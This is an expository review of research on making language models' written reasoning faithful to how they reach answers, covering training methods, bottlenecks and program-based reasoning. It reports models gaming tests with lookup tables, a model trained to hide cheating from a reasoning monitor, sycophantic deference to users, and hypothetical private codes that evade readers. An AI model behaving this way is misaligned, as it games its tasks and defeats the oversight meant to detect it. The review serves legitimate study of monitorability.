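Written reasoning gets the same step scores whether the model took its answer from that reasoning or computed it silently. To penalise silent computation, developers need information that the finished text doesn't contain. They can intervene inside the network during the update, run the model again with different reasoning or a different question, or compare several outputs for the same question. Yu and colleagues' CIR reward, for instance, reruns the model on shortened versions of its own reasoning.

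### Changing what an update can strengthen

An ordinary reinforcement learning update strengthens every route that made a rewarded answer likely, including direct attention from the answer tokens to the question. Jia and colleagues kept the outputs, rewards and advantages the same and changed only the update, in four alternative ways.

Their update mask cuts the direct route while the program computes the update. The attention that token *i* pays to token *j* depends on a score *z*ᵢⱼ, and a score of minus infinity means no attention at all:

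*z*ᵢⱼ ← −∞ for every answer token *i* and prompt token *j*

The model wrote its answer with the question in view, however, so this update applies to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the output. A gradient mask avoids the mismatch. It keeps the scores as they are and blocks only the learning signal:

*z*ᵢⱼ ← stop(*z*ᵢⱼ) for the same pairs of tokens

Here stop() leaves a number's value unchanged but makes the update treat it as a constant.

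With reasoning-only gradients, which Jia and colleagues call CoT Gradient, only the reasoning tokens can directly change the network's weights. A layer normally multiplies the numbers *X* at all positions by the same weights *W* and adds a constant *b*. The modified layer computes

output = (*m* ⊙ *X*)*W* + ((1 − *m*) ⊙ *X*) stop(*W*) + *b*

where *m* is 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies each position by its own value of *m*. The output is the same as usual. But the update can no longer adjust the weights on the basis of what happens at the answer tokens, which is where a model would most directly learn to copy a note.

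FACT, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, disturbs the network's internal representation of the question by a small amount:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ)

This shifts each number in the direction that increases the loss, and the update then trains the model to keep the loss low despite the shift. The shift should disrupt answers that depend on exact details of the question more than answers that depend on the written reasoning.

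Jia and colleagues first tried these methods on a 1-billion-parameter model, using the arithmetic problems in which a professor's guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom included them in its reasoning. All four methods made the guessed number appear in the reasoning more often. That measure is loose, because correct working also contains the number whenever the guess is right. A better test changed the guess either in the question or in the reasoning and compared how far each change shifted the answer:

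(shift from reasoning − shift from question) / (shift from reasoning + shift from question)

The result is 1 if only the reasoning matters and −1 if only the question does. It fell further below zero as ordinary training continued, but stayed near or above zero with either mask or with reasoning-only gradients. FACT gave less consistent results. A value near zero means the question still directly affects the answer about as much as the reasoning does, so these methods weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it. Reasoning-only gradients also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong.

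In another experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. Under every method, the models learned to write lookup tables of the tests' inputs and expected outputs. The smaller model eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. The methods differed in whether the table appeared in the reasoning.

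| Update | Extra computation grows with | Lookup table in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | almost never |
| Update mask | square of the text's length | often |
| Gradient mask | square of the text's length | almost never |
| Reasoning-only gradients | length | most consistently |
| FACT | length × number of layers affected | often |

The printed samples show that this disclosure can be minimal. In one, the model writes in its reasoning that the code doesn't handle empty input, then offers "a corrected version", which is the lookup table. A reader can spot the cheating, and the model can copy its answer from the reasoning, but the model still presents the table as a repair. The shortcut is now between the question and the reasoning, as in the run where a note led the model to write "47 × 6 = 272".

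The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a shortcut that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO-Math, a set of competition problems, without any hints, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Reasoning-only gradients did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints, nor did they make the model follow wrong hints less often. But when the model followed a wrong hint, some trace of it appeared in the reasoning about 90% of the time, while ordinary training made such traces rarer.

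Both masks were impractical for the DAPO-Math experiment because they don't work with efficient attention programs, which avoid storing the full table of scores between tokens. In the arithmetic experiment, a question and its output could total at most 1,024 tokens, which gives about a million scores per table. The limit for DAPO-Math was 11,024 tokens, or about 122 million scores per table, and the network has many such tables. Jia and colleagues tested just one method, reasoning-only gradients, at this scale, so the evidence that accuracy doesn't suffer comes from one method on one model.

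*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to supervised training, in which a model imitates worked solutions. The method gives less weight to a training example if its learning signal falls mainly on the answer tokens and barely resembles a reference signal meant to represent genuine reasoning.

All these changes apply only during training. When people use the model, its answer tokens can attend to the question again, so the answer can still bypass the reasoning.

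### Penalising an answer that stays the same

If an answer depends on the reasoning, breaking the reasoning should change it. *Making Reasoning Matter* turned this test into a training method, FRODO, in 2024. One small model learns to write reasoning and another learns to answer from it. The answering model sees each question with correct reasoning and with altered reasoning that leads to a different answer. Its loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

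−log P(right answer | question, correct reasoning)

−log P(other answer | question, altered reasoning)

max(0, 1 − (score of right answer after correct reasoning − its score after altered reasoning))

Given the question 47 × 36 and working that contains "47 × 6 = 272", the model would learn to answer 1,682. The last part reaches zero once the right answer scores at least 1 higher after the correct reasoning. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, but describes the version given here.)

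The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter model on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. After FRODO, altered reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary training on written reasoning. Accuracy with the model's own reasoning rose from 65.1% to 82.1%. On a second set of questions, altered reasoning had only slightly more effect than before, lowering accuracy by 31.2 points compared with 29.2.

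Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, dropped the requirement that the new answer follow from the altered reasoning. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), rewards any change:

loss = task loss − λ × D(answer given original reasoning ‖ answer given altered reasoning)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the model sees the question in both cases. A small network chooses the alteration, such as turning a plus into a minus, and a checker confirms that the original reasoning is valid and the altered version isn't. The table shows results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly.

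| Training | Accuracy | Answer changes after a logical alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Process supervision | 82.1% | 45.7% |
| Process reward model | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| CSR | 80.5% | 85.1% |

In the middle rows, training on steps roughly doubled how often a broken step changed the answer, though about half of the answers still stayed the same. This supports the view that a model is more likely to use its steps once they are reliable, a question that the main studies of process supervision left open.

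CSR added 8.7% overhead to training, because Akter and colleagues computed the penalty on only some tokens and introduced it gradually. The full version added 92.5% and raised the share of changed answers by only about one point. The need for a checker is a bigger obstacle outside mathematics and logic. The share of changed answers on GSM8K fell to 71.8% with a checker that had 61.3% precision. CSR's gain shrank to 16.6 points on open questions that the model answered from retrieved documents.

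A model could also exploit the formula by computing 1,692 silently, comparing it with the working, and giving some other number whenever the two disagree. Its answer would change after every planted mistake, but it would still get the correct answer directly from the question. When Akter and colleagues tested kinds of alteration they had left out of training, 64–76% of answers changed. This makes it unlikely that the model learned a trick tied to particular symbols, but a model that had learned to detect errors in general would pass the same test.

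Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, planted irrelevant facts instead of logical errors. They replaced step *i* with, say, an unrelated equation, had the model continue from there, and scored the effect on the original answer:

*s*ᵢ = log P(answer | question, original reasoning) − log P(answer | question, new reasoning)

A score of 3 means that the answer became about 20 times less likely. The model was trained on the text after the planted step in continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8, with more weight given to higher scores. Training on the planted step itself would have taught the model to write irrelevant facts.

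LIFT raised the average score on grade-school mathematics for all three models, with Qwen3-8B's rising from 0.58 to 1.33. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on these problems fell from 50% to 41%, a larger drop than their margins of error allow. For the larger models, training took ten minutes, but preparing the 1,000 training questions took about a day because every step needs its own continuation.

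Part of LIFT works against its purpose. Swaroop and colleagues append the correct answer to the continuations with the greatest weight, even if the disrupted reasoning leads to a different answer. The model then learns to give a correct answer after text that doesn't support it. Leaving out the training on answers raised Qwen3-8B's score to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

### Should a planted mistake change the answer?

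These methods treat resisting mistakes as a fault, although a good reasoner should notice that 47 × 6 isn't 272. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, altering the reasoning on grade-school problems lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points but GPT-4's by only 21. GPT-4 often recognised that the altered steps were wrong and continued with correct ones, which lowered its score on the measure.

In an example from Akter and colleagues, the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the reasoning has been altered to include the line "20 + 8 = 12". An ordinary model still answers 12. The model trained with CSR takes the plus sign from the reasoning, redoes the sum and answers 28, which is wrong for the problem and doesn't match the total written in the line. This shows that its answer depends on its reasoning, but if a model makes such a mistake itself, the same habit will carry the mistake into its answer.

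There is still a case for this sensitivity. If answers reliably follow the steps, a reader who finds a false step knows not to trust the answer, and one who finds none has checked what produced it. The reader loses that assurance if the model repairs a false step silently, because they can't inspect where the right answer came from. An openly stated correction preserves it because the reader can check the correction too.

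A useful penalty would therefore apply only to silent repair, but CSR and LIFT can't make that distinction. CSR takes the answer immediately after the altered reasoning, so the model can't write a correction first. LIFT lets the model continue but discards continuations that score below 0.5, which Swaroop and colleagues say typically ignore the planted step or correct it. The training data therefore contains few examples of good correction. Keeping the open corrections would require a dependable way to recognise them, but the labels in Jia and Mu's study varied greatly with the wording of the instructions.

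### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Instead of damaging the reasoning, a developer can reward it for being informative. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave a second model, the simulator, a question along with the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator then had to predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question:

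score = 1 if simulator(question, reasoning, answer, changed question) = the model's actual answer to the changed question, and 0 otherwise

For instance, the original question might include the note with 1,682 and the changed version might leave it out. If the model answers 1,682 with the note and 1,692 without it, its reasoning has to show that the note changed the answer. If the answer is the same either way, the reasoning must not attribute it to the note.

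When reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to mention the note's influence, and the simulator checked the new version. Training then used the successful texts as examples to imitate and the failed ones as examples to avoid:

loss = −*R* log P(good text) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − P(bad text))

The weight *R* accounts for whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. Rewriting reached a given level about five times faster than reinforcement learning on the same score, and worked better on kinds of hint absent from training.

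On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator recognised 87% of hint-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually changed by at most one or two points. In one test, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion but justified agreeing with her by saying the act was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was clearly inconsiderate, said that it would adjust its response to her view, and gave the same answer as before.

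The model still defers to her. Hase and Potts aimed only to have it state in its reasoning what had swayed its answer. Nothing in the loss makes the answer depend on that admission, so the model might give the same answer if someone deleted the admission. Testing that would require editing the new reasoning.

The training also generalised unevenly. The monitoring score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. When the changed questions were more varied, for example asking about a different mineral or swapping "most" for "least", the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that improvement came from changes in the answers rather than the reasoning. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports similar limits. Two 8-billion-parameter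 models learned through reinforcement learning to disclose inserted words or user opinions that had affected their answers, but training on one kind of insertion transferred weakly or not at all to the other.

### Rewarding information about the output

A developer can't prepare a test for every hidden influence. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed rewarding I(A;C|P), the information that the reasoning adds about the answer for someone who already knows the prompt. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) later used this reward alone to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative.

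For each prompt, the model writes *n* pieces of reasoning with their outputs. The reward for output *i* compares how likely it is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all of them:

reward*ᵢ* = [log P(output*ᵢ* | prompt, reasoning*ᵢ*) − log(average over *k* of P(output*ᵢ* | prompt, reasoning*ₖ*))] / length of output*ᵢ*

Suppose one of four texts says that the model will use the note, and 1,682 has a probability of 0.9 after that text and 0.1 after each of the others. The average probability is 0.3, so the reward for that text is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, before dividing by the length. If 1,682 is equally likely after all four texts, the reward is zero.

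This reward tests whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer, without planting mistakes, by swapping the reasoning for other texts that the model wrote. But it can't penalise a model for working out a product without using its written reasoning. If the model answers 1,692 with near certainty after every text, all the rewards are about zero, so training can't favour one text over another. The reward can make an answer depend on its reasoning only on questions where the model's outputs vary.

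Information about the output also needn't be the information that a reader wants. Let Y be some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats. Anwar and colleagues' first paper splits the information as follows:

I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|P,Y)

The reasoning could predict a program's variable names perfectly but reveal nothing about cheating. All the information would then be in the last term. In principle, the reasoning could also just state the output in advance, although Anwar and colleagues didn't see this happen.

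A private code is another danger. A model could learn to begin with "Let me see" when it is going to answer 1,682 and with "Let me think" when it is going to answer 1,692. The reward would rise, but a reader who doesn't know the code would learn nothing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* makes such codes costly by limiting how far the model may change what it outputs after a given text:

maximise the reward for the least informative reasoning, subject to D(new outputs given the reasoning ‖ original outputs given the reasoning) ≤ ε

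D here is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (new probability)² / (original probability) over all outputs, minus 1. Suppose that after "Let me see" the original model gave 1,682 a probability of 0.1 and 1,692 a probability of 0.9. Reversing these probabilities to create the code would give a divergence of about 7.1, above the limits of 0.2 to 1 used in the experiments. The model can still write different reasoning, provided the original model would have drawn much the same conclusion from it. A code that the original model already used would add nothing to D.

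Anwar and colleagues tested the constraint on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor that has access only to the reasoning.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
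| With the constraint (ε = 0.4) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, the model stopped cheating in many programs, but those programs were wrong. The model solved far more tasks when the constraint was added, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

A further experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that the improvement came almost entirely from the text of the reasoning. They had the original model write programs using the retrained model's reasoning, and it solved 47.6% of the tasks, against 12.0% with its own reasoning. The retrained model solved 48.2% when it wrote both the reasoning and the programs. This is unusually direct evidence that reasoning carries an answer. The evidence from science questions is weaker, because the share of texts with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, well within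 the margins of error.

### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Developers often train models to reason more briefly, because every token costs computation. Anwar and colleagues did this to gpt-oss-120b, using groups of answers to graduate-level science questions. When every answer in a group was right, they reduced the reward for any output longer than the median:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

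After 200 training steps, the median reasoning length on science questions had fallen from 681 tokens to 230. Another language model rated how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the output, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Accuracy on competition mathematics dropped from 78% to 59%, so the training had cut useful reasoning as well as padding.

Training with the information reward then recovered 56.3% of the lost rating on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the token reduction. On competition mathematics, it recovered 23.6% of the lost rating, kept 72.5% of the token reduction and raised accuracy to 64%. The ratings warrant some caution because an appendix lists 3.465 for the recovered model on science questions, below the 3.480 reported for the compressed model it started from. The two sets of ratings presumably come from different rounds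 of judging.

Reasoning can become shorter without weakening its link to the answer. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning according to how much its tokens influence the answer. For each output, the method first reduces the network's attention to every reasoning token, then searches for the tokens whose attention must be restored to make the right answer likely again. The reward averages over all the tokens, so filler lowers it. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 44% fewer tokens on grade-school mathematics and 46% fewer on general exam questions. The chance that at least one of four attempts was right hardly changed, although this measure can hide a fall in the accuracy of single attempts.

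Höth and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the shorter text reflects the model's reasoning better. They also warn that their reward might discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which mark where a model starts to correct a mistake. As with LIFT, measuring influence on the final answer can undervalue corrections.

### When is it safe to train the reasoning text?

Rewarding or penalising reasoning text directly can teach a model to hide what it is doing instead of changing its behaviour. Jia and colleagues cite *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict?* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) on when such training helps and when it harms. The paper's title suggests a way to sort the cases.

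A reward on the reasoning text conflicts with a reward on the output if the highest-scoring output requires reasoning that the text reward penalises. For example, if tests reward cheating and a monitor penalises any mention of it, a model gets the most reward by cheating and leaving it out of its reasoning. The two rewards are aligned when better text also makes better outputs easier to produce, as with the accurate win rates that helped a model choose its chess moves. A rule about which language to write in is roughly orthogonal, since it rarely affects which answer gets the reward. By this test, training on the text is safe if the rewards are aligned or orthogonal and risky if they conflict.

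Reasoning-only gradients don't create this conflict because they put no separate reward on the text. Hase and Potts reward admissions of influence without punishing the influence itself, so the model gains little by hiding it, but the conflict would return if a developer later penalised the admitted behaviour. Anwar and colleagues' reward doesn't single out any behaviour, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. Their first paper combined it with rewards for the task and for satisfying a monitor, and it prevented the model from learning to conceal its cheating. Their later paper uses it as a separate stage to repair reasoning that has already become less informative, but doesn't test whether the repair survives further training on tasks or against a monitor.

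## What happens when the answer is computed from the reasoning alone?

Changes to the reward or the update can weaken the direct route from question to answer, but the trained model can still use it. A bottleneck permanently removes that route because one part of the system reads the question and writes the reasoning, and another part reads only the reasoning and produces the answer.

If the prompt contains the problem 47 × 36 and the note with 1,682, the answering part still receives only the written working, so it can't copy 1,682 from the note. The note can change the answer only by changing the working.

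The question is therefore screened off by construction: I(P;A|C) is exactly zero, however capable the model becomes. This would also hold for an answering part that ignored the text, so training has to make the text useful. The design also implies that

I(P;A) ≤ I(P;C)

so the answer can't contain more information about the question than the text does. But even a short text can contain a lot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so 50 tokens can carry 830 bits. A choice among four options takes 2.

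### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to work this way. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the text. The same network plays both parts. It reads the question *q* and writes the reasoning *c*, then a program removes the question and the network predicts the answer *a*:

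P(*c*, *a* | *q*) = *u*(*c* | *q*) × π(*a* | *c*)

In an ordinary model, the last factor would be π(*a* | *q*, *c*). The reward compares the model with a frozen copy of its untrained self, which writes its own reasoning *c*′:

reward = ln π(right answer | *c*) − ln π′(right answer | *c*′)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 after the trained model's text and 0.05 after the frozen model's, the reward is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. Unlike a reward of 1 or 0, it rises whenever the text makes the right answer more probable, even if the model's first choice is still wrong.

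As in DeepSeek-R1's training, the update compares each text's reward with the mean of its group. All the texts in a group share the same frozen baseline score, so subtracting the mean cancels it out. In the published algorithm, the baseline therefore shows how much the model has improved but doesn't affect what it learns. The update makes texts with above-average rewards more likely, and the right answer more likely after each text. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 discourages the writer from producing text unlike what the frozen model would write.

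The reasoning can be at most 50 to 150 tokens long, depending on the task. In one experiment, the model had 50 tokens of reasoning before predicting the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article, so it couldn't write out the whole continuation in advance. On ordinary questions, the answer is shorter than the cap, so the cap doesn't keep the answer out of the reasoning.

Viteri and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with one that still had access to the question when it answered. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, MMLU covers many exam subjects, SVAMP has short word problems, and the arithmetic task is to add fifteen numbers.

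| Task | Before training | Answers from the text alone | Answers from question and text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | +1.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | −13.2 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| **Average** | **19.2%** | **66.6%** | **70.2%** | **−3.6** |

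The average gap of 3.6 points looks small because three of the five differences are close to zero and well within the margins of error. MMLU accounts for 2.6 of those points. On that task, hiding the question reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth, and the margins of error are only about 2.5 points.

Part of the loss comes from the training recipe. With the same bottleneck but without normalised rewards, the model reached 62.8% on MMLU. When the update trained only the writing, the GSM8K score rose to 62.2%, close to the unrestricted model's. But picking the best of several recipes for each task favours the bottlenecked model, because the unrestricted model had only one recipe.

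The gains over the untrained model should also be read with caution. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to fit something useful into the token limit. In one sample, the untrained model used up its tokens on general advice about addition and never added anything, while the trained model added one number at a time. Training didn't always produce such a method. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the sums.

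Viteri and colleagues also damaged the finished texts by deleting tokens, swapping characters or cutting off one end. The restricted model lost 25.0 points more accuracy than the unrestricted one on ARC-Challenge and 11.2 more on SVAMP, but 1.5 fewer on arithmetic. The design should produce a larger loss in the restricted model, since the unrestricted one can still read the question. A larger loss therefore doesn't show that the text contains reasoning. In the Wikipedia experiment, a sample of the trained model's text is mostly a shortened copy of the passage.

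### An answer settled before the writing begins

The writer still sees the question and the note, so it could find an answer first and then write lines to fit. The final answer would still depend on the text, but the writer wouldn't have used the lines above the total to find it. Fu and colleagues call such text a post-hoc explanation of a "latent belief", and think models most likely mix reasoning with explaining. A bottleneck doesn't change that mixture.

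Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and claim only that the text is enough to produce the answer. They give three reasons to think the writer rarely uses the loophole.

One claim is that a network can do only a limited amount of work while it reads the question. This is convincing for sums of fifteen numbers, which the untrained model almost never got right, but less so for school science, where Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short rarely changed the answer. The limit also rises as models get better at computing without writing out their reasoning.

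The penalty for unusual text is meant to discourage codes. Suppose the frozen model uses both openings from the earlier example of a code, "Let me see" and "Let me think", equally often, and the writer learns to use one for yes and the other for no. The writer then drifts from the frozen model by ln 2, or 0.69, which gives a penalty of 0.07 at a weight of 0.1. If the answering part would otherwise have to guess, the code raises the log-probability of the right answer by up to 0.69. The training program rescales that gain, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty looks like a weak deterrent. A better reason to doubt that codes appear is that the writer can simply state the answer. "The answer is 1,692" is ordinary text, and nothing in the reward penalizes it.

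The remaining argument is that other models can use the text. As Llama's training on GSM8K progressed, its reasoning also made the right answers more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to decode anything elaborate, so this is good evidence against a private code. But it is no evidence that Llama calculated the answer in the text rather than just stating it there. One sample works out how much more the largest frog weighs than the smallest, and its last sentence gives the correct figure of 108 pounds. GPT-2 only has to copy that number, which it could do in either case.

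Jia and Mu's test, in which the model must continue after a planted mistake, would help distinguish these cases. Viteri and colleagues altered only finished texts, which tests the part that answers but not the part that writes them.

### Masking the question instead of deleting it

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question in place but uses a mask to stop the answer tokens from attending to it. Jia and colleagues' update mask does the same, but the mask in *CASE* stays on when people use the model. To prepare the model for the mask, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune it on four versions of each example.

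| Question | Reasoning | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Right answer |
| Original | Leads to a different answer | That different answer |
| Adds that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer | Correct | Right answer |
| Removed | Correct | Right answer |

Only the first version also trains the model to write the reasoning, so it doesn't learn to produce the false reasoning in the second.

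Across three models and four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 74.9%, about the same as the best competing method in each case. Wang and colleagues also tested the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the easier ARC science questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | Answer changes when only the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|
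| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from the mask. Without the mask, the model still gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when dots replaced its reasoning, even though the training examples were designed to make it follow that reasoning.

However, a mask blocks less than deletion does, because the internal states at the reasoning tokens can still carry information about the question, such as the 1,682 in the note. Wang and colleagues accept this and count such information as part of the reasoning, but a person reading the text can't see it.

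Their own results suggest that the leak matters. On StrategyQA, they masked the entire question, kept the written reasoning fixed and swapped in a different question, which changed 65% of Llama's true-or-false answers. If no information about the new question had got through, both answers would have come from the same distribution. If each were "true" with probability *p*, they would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. So unless many of the answers were neither "true" nor "false", information about the question must have reached them through the states at the reasoning tokens.

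In the main experiments on StrategyQA, Wang and colleagues masked only 80% of the question, so that the model would still have access to what it had to judge. Swapping the question then changed 48% of Llama's answers, compared with 38% for the original model. On multiple-choice questions, the options also stay visible and may reveal part of the answer.

Wang and colleagues prefer masking to deletion because it scored better after the same training. On the easier ARC questions, accuracy was 94.4% with the mask and 93.8% with the question deleted, and the mask also did much better on most of the dependence tests. Oddly, swapping the question changed 20% of the answers even when the program had deleted the question. The options may have changed along with the question, or random sampling may have changed some answers. Either way, the test measured more than the question's influence, so it can't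 show that masking makes the answer depend more heavily on the text than deletion does.

### Giving each step less to read

The loophole in Markovian training exists because the part that sees the question can write anything. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) split each reasoning step into selecting facts and drawing a conclusion from them. This more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on a set of ten logic tasks, with five worked examples in the prompt. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) then trained a separate network for each job and hid the question from the one that draws conclusions.

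The selector takes the question and a supplied list of statements, but can output only labels such as "sent 3". A program looks up those sentences and passes them to the inference network, which writes what follows from them. The conclusion joins the list for the next round. After each round, a network called the halter takes the question and the latest conclusion and outputs only whether the conclusion is enough to answer. If it is, the halter runs again without the question and selects the answer option closest to the conclusion.

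In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selector picks the statements that a runway is a pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. In the next round, it adds the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion. The inference network outputs the statement that more runways usually reduce congestion, and the halter matches this to the option of building more runways.

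If the selector chooses two of 25 statements, there are 300 possible pairs, so it passes on about 8 bits per round. It can't write down an answer it has already worked out, but it can still favour one by choosing statements that support it and leaving out those that count against it. Every step might then be valid even though the evidence was one-sided. The full system also explores several lines of reasoning and keeps those that another network rates most highly. That network sees the question, which gives the question another way to influence the answer.

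On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, Creswell and Shanahan's full system was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a network of the same size that wrote a whole proof and then answered. When they removed the facts needed for a proof, a version of their system without the search lost 48.8 points, mostly because it declined to answer. The proof-writing network lost only 4.3, so it had mostly been answering without a proper proof. Computing the answer from the reasoning alone went along with higher accuracy here, but these tasks supply every fact the system needs and correct proofs to train on, and most questions come with neither.

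*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea without supplied facts. To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes a subquestion about each band's founding year, answers each in a separate context (1996 and 2004), and then answers the original question. A hint in the original question can't affect the years unless a subquestion repeats it.

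| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Points lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 |

Most of the greater sensitivity to mistakes came from the format of questions and short answers, since it appeared even when everything was in one context. The smaller effect of a wrong suggestion came from answering the subquestions in separate contexts. This lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because some subquestions made no sense on their own. It also doesn't force the final answer to depend on the subanswers, because the final step sees the original question, including the suggestion, and can ignore them.

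### Programs as reasoning

If the reasoning is a program, an interpreter can compute the answer. An interpreter is software that runs code line by line, so it has no memorised answers to use instead. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into subproblems in ordinary language and write code for each one, in Python or another language suited to the task. An interpreter or a similar solver then produced the answer. With the models GPT-4 and Codex, the method set records on seven datasets, with an accuracy of at least 95% on six of them, so computing the answer from the reasoning needn't reduce accuracy on tasks that suit code.

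For 47 × 36, a model might write:

```
tens = 47 * 30
ones = 47 * 6
print(tens + ones)
```

The interpreter prints 1692. If someone changes the 6 in the code to a 7, it prints 1739. The answer depends on the code by construction. The code also specifies every operation used to compute the answer, which a chain of thought read by a neural network never does.

The code doesn't show why the model wrote it. If the second line is `ones = 272`, the program prints 1682, and the model may have worked backward from the note to get that number. The whole program could also be:

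```
# 47 * 30 = 1410, 47 * 6 = 282
print(1682)
```

The interpreter skips the first line because it is a comment, so the comment can differ from what the code does. The same is true of any plain-language explanation alongside the code.

A program can also compute the wrong thing. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for a solver, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) examined a model's answers to 60 competition problems and traced 36.0% of the wrong ones to code that ran without errors but had flawed logic. The model tended to accept such results without checking them further.

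In some newer systems, the model switches between writing and running code, then gives the final answer itself, so it could ignore what the interpreter printed. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model that writes an average of 349 lines of code per problem. The researchers had to measure separately whether its answers came from the interpreter's output.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied how often models work out the answer before they write the program. They collected 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks, and instructed the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of attempts, the model still tried out or ruled out possible values in its reasoning before writing the program, often until it reached a complete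 answer.

Most programs then worked out the answer again. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 took something from the earlier answer. Forty-seven just printed it, and 88 contained some of its values, like the line with 272. The other 28 searched for a solution, but in an order that led to the answer the model already had. gpt-oss-120b wrote 40 of the 47 that just printed the answer, all of them Python programs for planning meetings.

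When the earlier answer was wrong, all 19 programs that simply printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 independent programs were right. Another 37 of those 84 produced the same wrong answer as before. The model may have misread the problem both times, or the language model that classified the programs may have missed a subtler form of copying. When the earlier answer was right, all 26 programs that simply printed it passed, so checking only the output can't distinguish them from real solutions.

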